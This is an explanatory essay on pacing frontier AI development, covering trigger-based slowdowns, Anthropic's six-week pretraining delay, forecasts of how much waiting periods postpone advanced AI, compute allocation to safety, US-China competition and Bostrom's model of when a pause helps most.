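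Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes relying on a danger signal at all. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff, where even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should not wait until then to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also finds promises to stop later hard to believe, and thinks that a pause with no date set in advance could take other countries by surprise and leave too little time to negotiate. The AI Futures Project adds that by the time everyone agrees that AI has passed a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

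These are good reasons to begin slow preparations without waiting for a trigger. They are weaker reasons not to use a trigger for the last few months of preparation, since the alternative may be to run costly measures for years before anyone needs them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei might extend. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

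While pretraining is delayed, the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues and the company is moving technical staff to work on safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

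The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous AI would arrive. The table gives the medians Lifland reported. The estimates for both waiting periods assume that the developer keeps the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Step | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
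| 14-day wait before research use | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and AI systems keep finding better methods, which the company can use when training begins in January. The resulting AI will be late, but probably better than one whose training began in November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay.

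A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. The company uses each model to help build the next, so the delays add up. Research can continue during each wait because the company can still use its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

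All these figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed its assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge whether research has real value, its forecast for AI that beats top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is far larger than the effect of any waiting period in the table.

Engineers who have to secure this particular model's weights before it exists get six more weeks, while a legislature preparing for the arrival of dangerous AI in general gets two or three days. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, each extra year lowers the chance that a measure that takes two years to put in place will be late by about nine percentage points, so three days lower it by less than a tenth of a point, and four months would lower it by about three points.

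Outsiders also have to trust that the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a false claim. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

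### Safety work without a slowdown

Slowing down frees staff and computing power for safety work, but a company could also take computing power from serving customers. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compared the two sources in a model. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed was 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cut it to 51 per cent; if it was 25 per cent, the same shift cut it to 14 per cent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point.

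This result is encouraging for work that mainly needs computing power. It doesn't help with construction or legislation, which need time, because taking computing power from customers doesn't delay the arrival of dangerous AI.

### Competitors, China and an international agreement

If one company slows down alone, its rivals catch up. According to Amodei, US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed an open letter arguing that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

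A law could slow all US companies at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the US lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A purely domestic slowdown could therefore gain about a year at most, which is enough time for RAND's urgent security measures but only a fifth of the SL5 schedule.

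Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China got close. It also argues that racing ahead with poor security may not preserve the lead, since China could steal the resulting AI. If US companies used a slowdown to secure their model weights, they might end up further ahead.

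An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but it would also take time to put in place. The US and China would have to agree on auditors, find hidden chips and check that companies were not secretly training new models. If they made a deal without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Equipment that limits chips to running finished models would make an agreement cheaper and quicker to set up, so engineers would need to develop it before the two countries reach a deal.

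A long agreement is also dangerous because chips not used for training pile up. If the deal collapses, companies could turn all of them to AI research at once, and progress might then be faster than if there had never been a slowdown.

### When a pause helps most

Bostrom's model weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the deaths that it might prevent. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases average life expectancy when

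(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result comes from considering only the length of existing people's lives. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent them from being born.

Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until an AI system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can't study such a system before then. After that, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a long slowdown. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach that system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. A longer pause adds little safety, and people continue to die of other causes in the meantime.

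This fits Amodei's view that a slowdown is worth more now than it would have been in 2023. The AI Futures Project also considers time late in development the most valuable, since more capable AI can help with the research. But it would start slowing down no later than when AI can replace a company's software engineers, because it doubts that anyone would manage to stop after that. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a company or government would be willing to pause when it had nearly built superintelligence. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

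A late pause would not help much with laws or buildings, which take as long to pass or build after the system exists as before. Some of them would also have to be ready when the pause began, because the developer would be holding the most valuable weights in the world and foreign states would have months to steal them. If its SL5 site took six months to activate, the developer would have to start activating it at least six months before training produced the system it planned to study.
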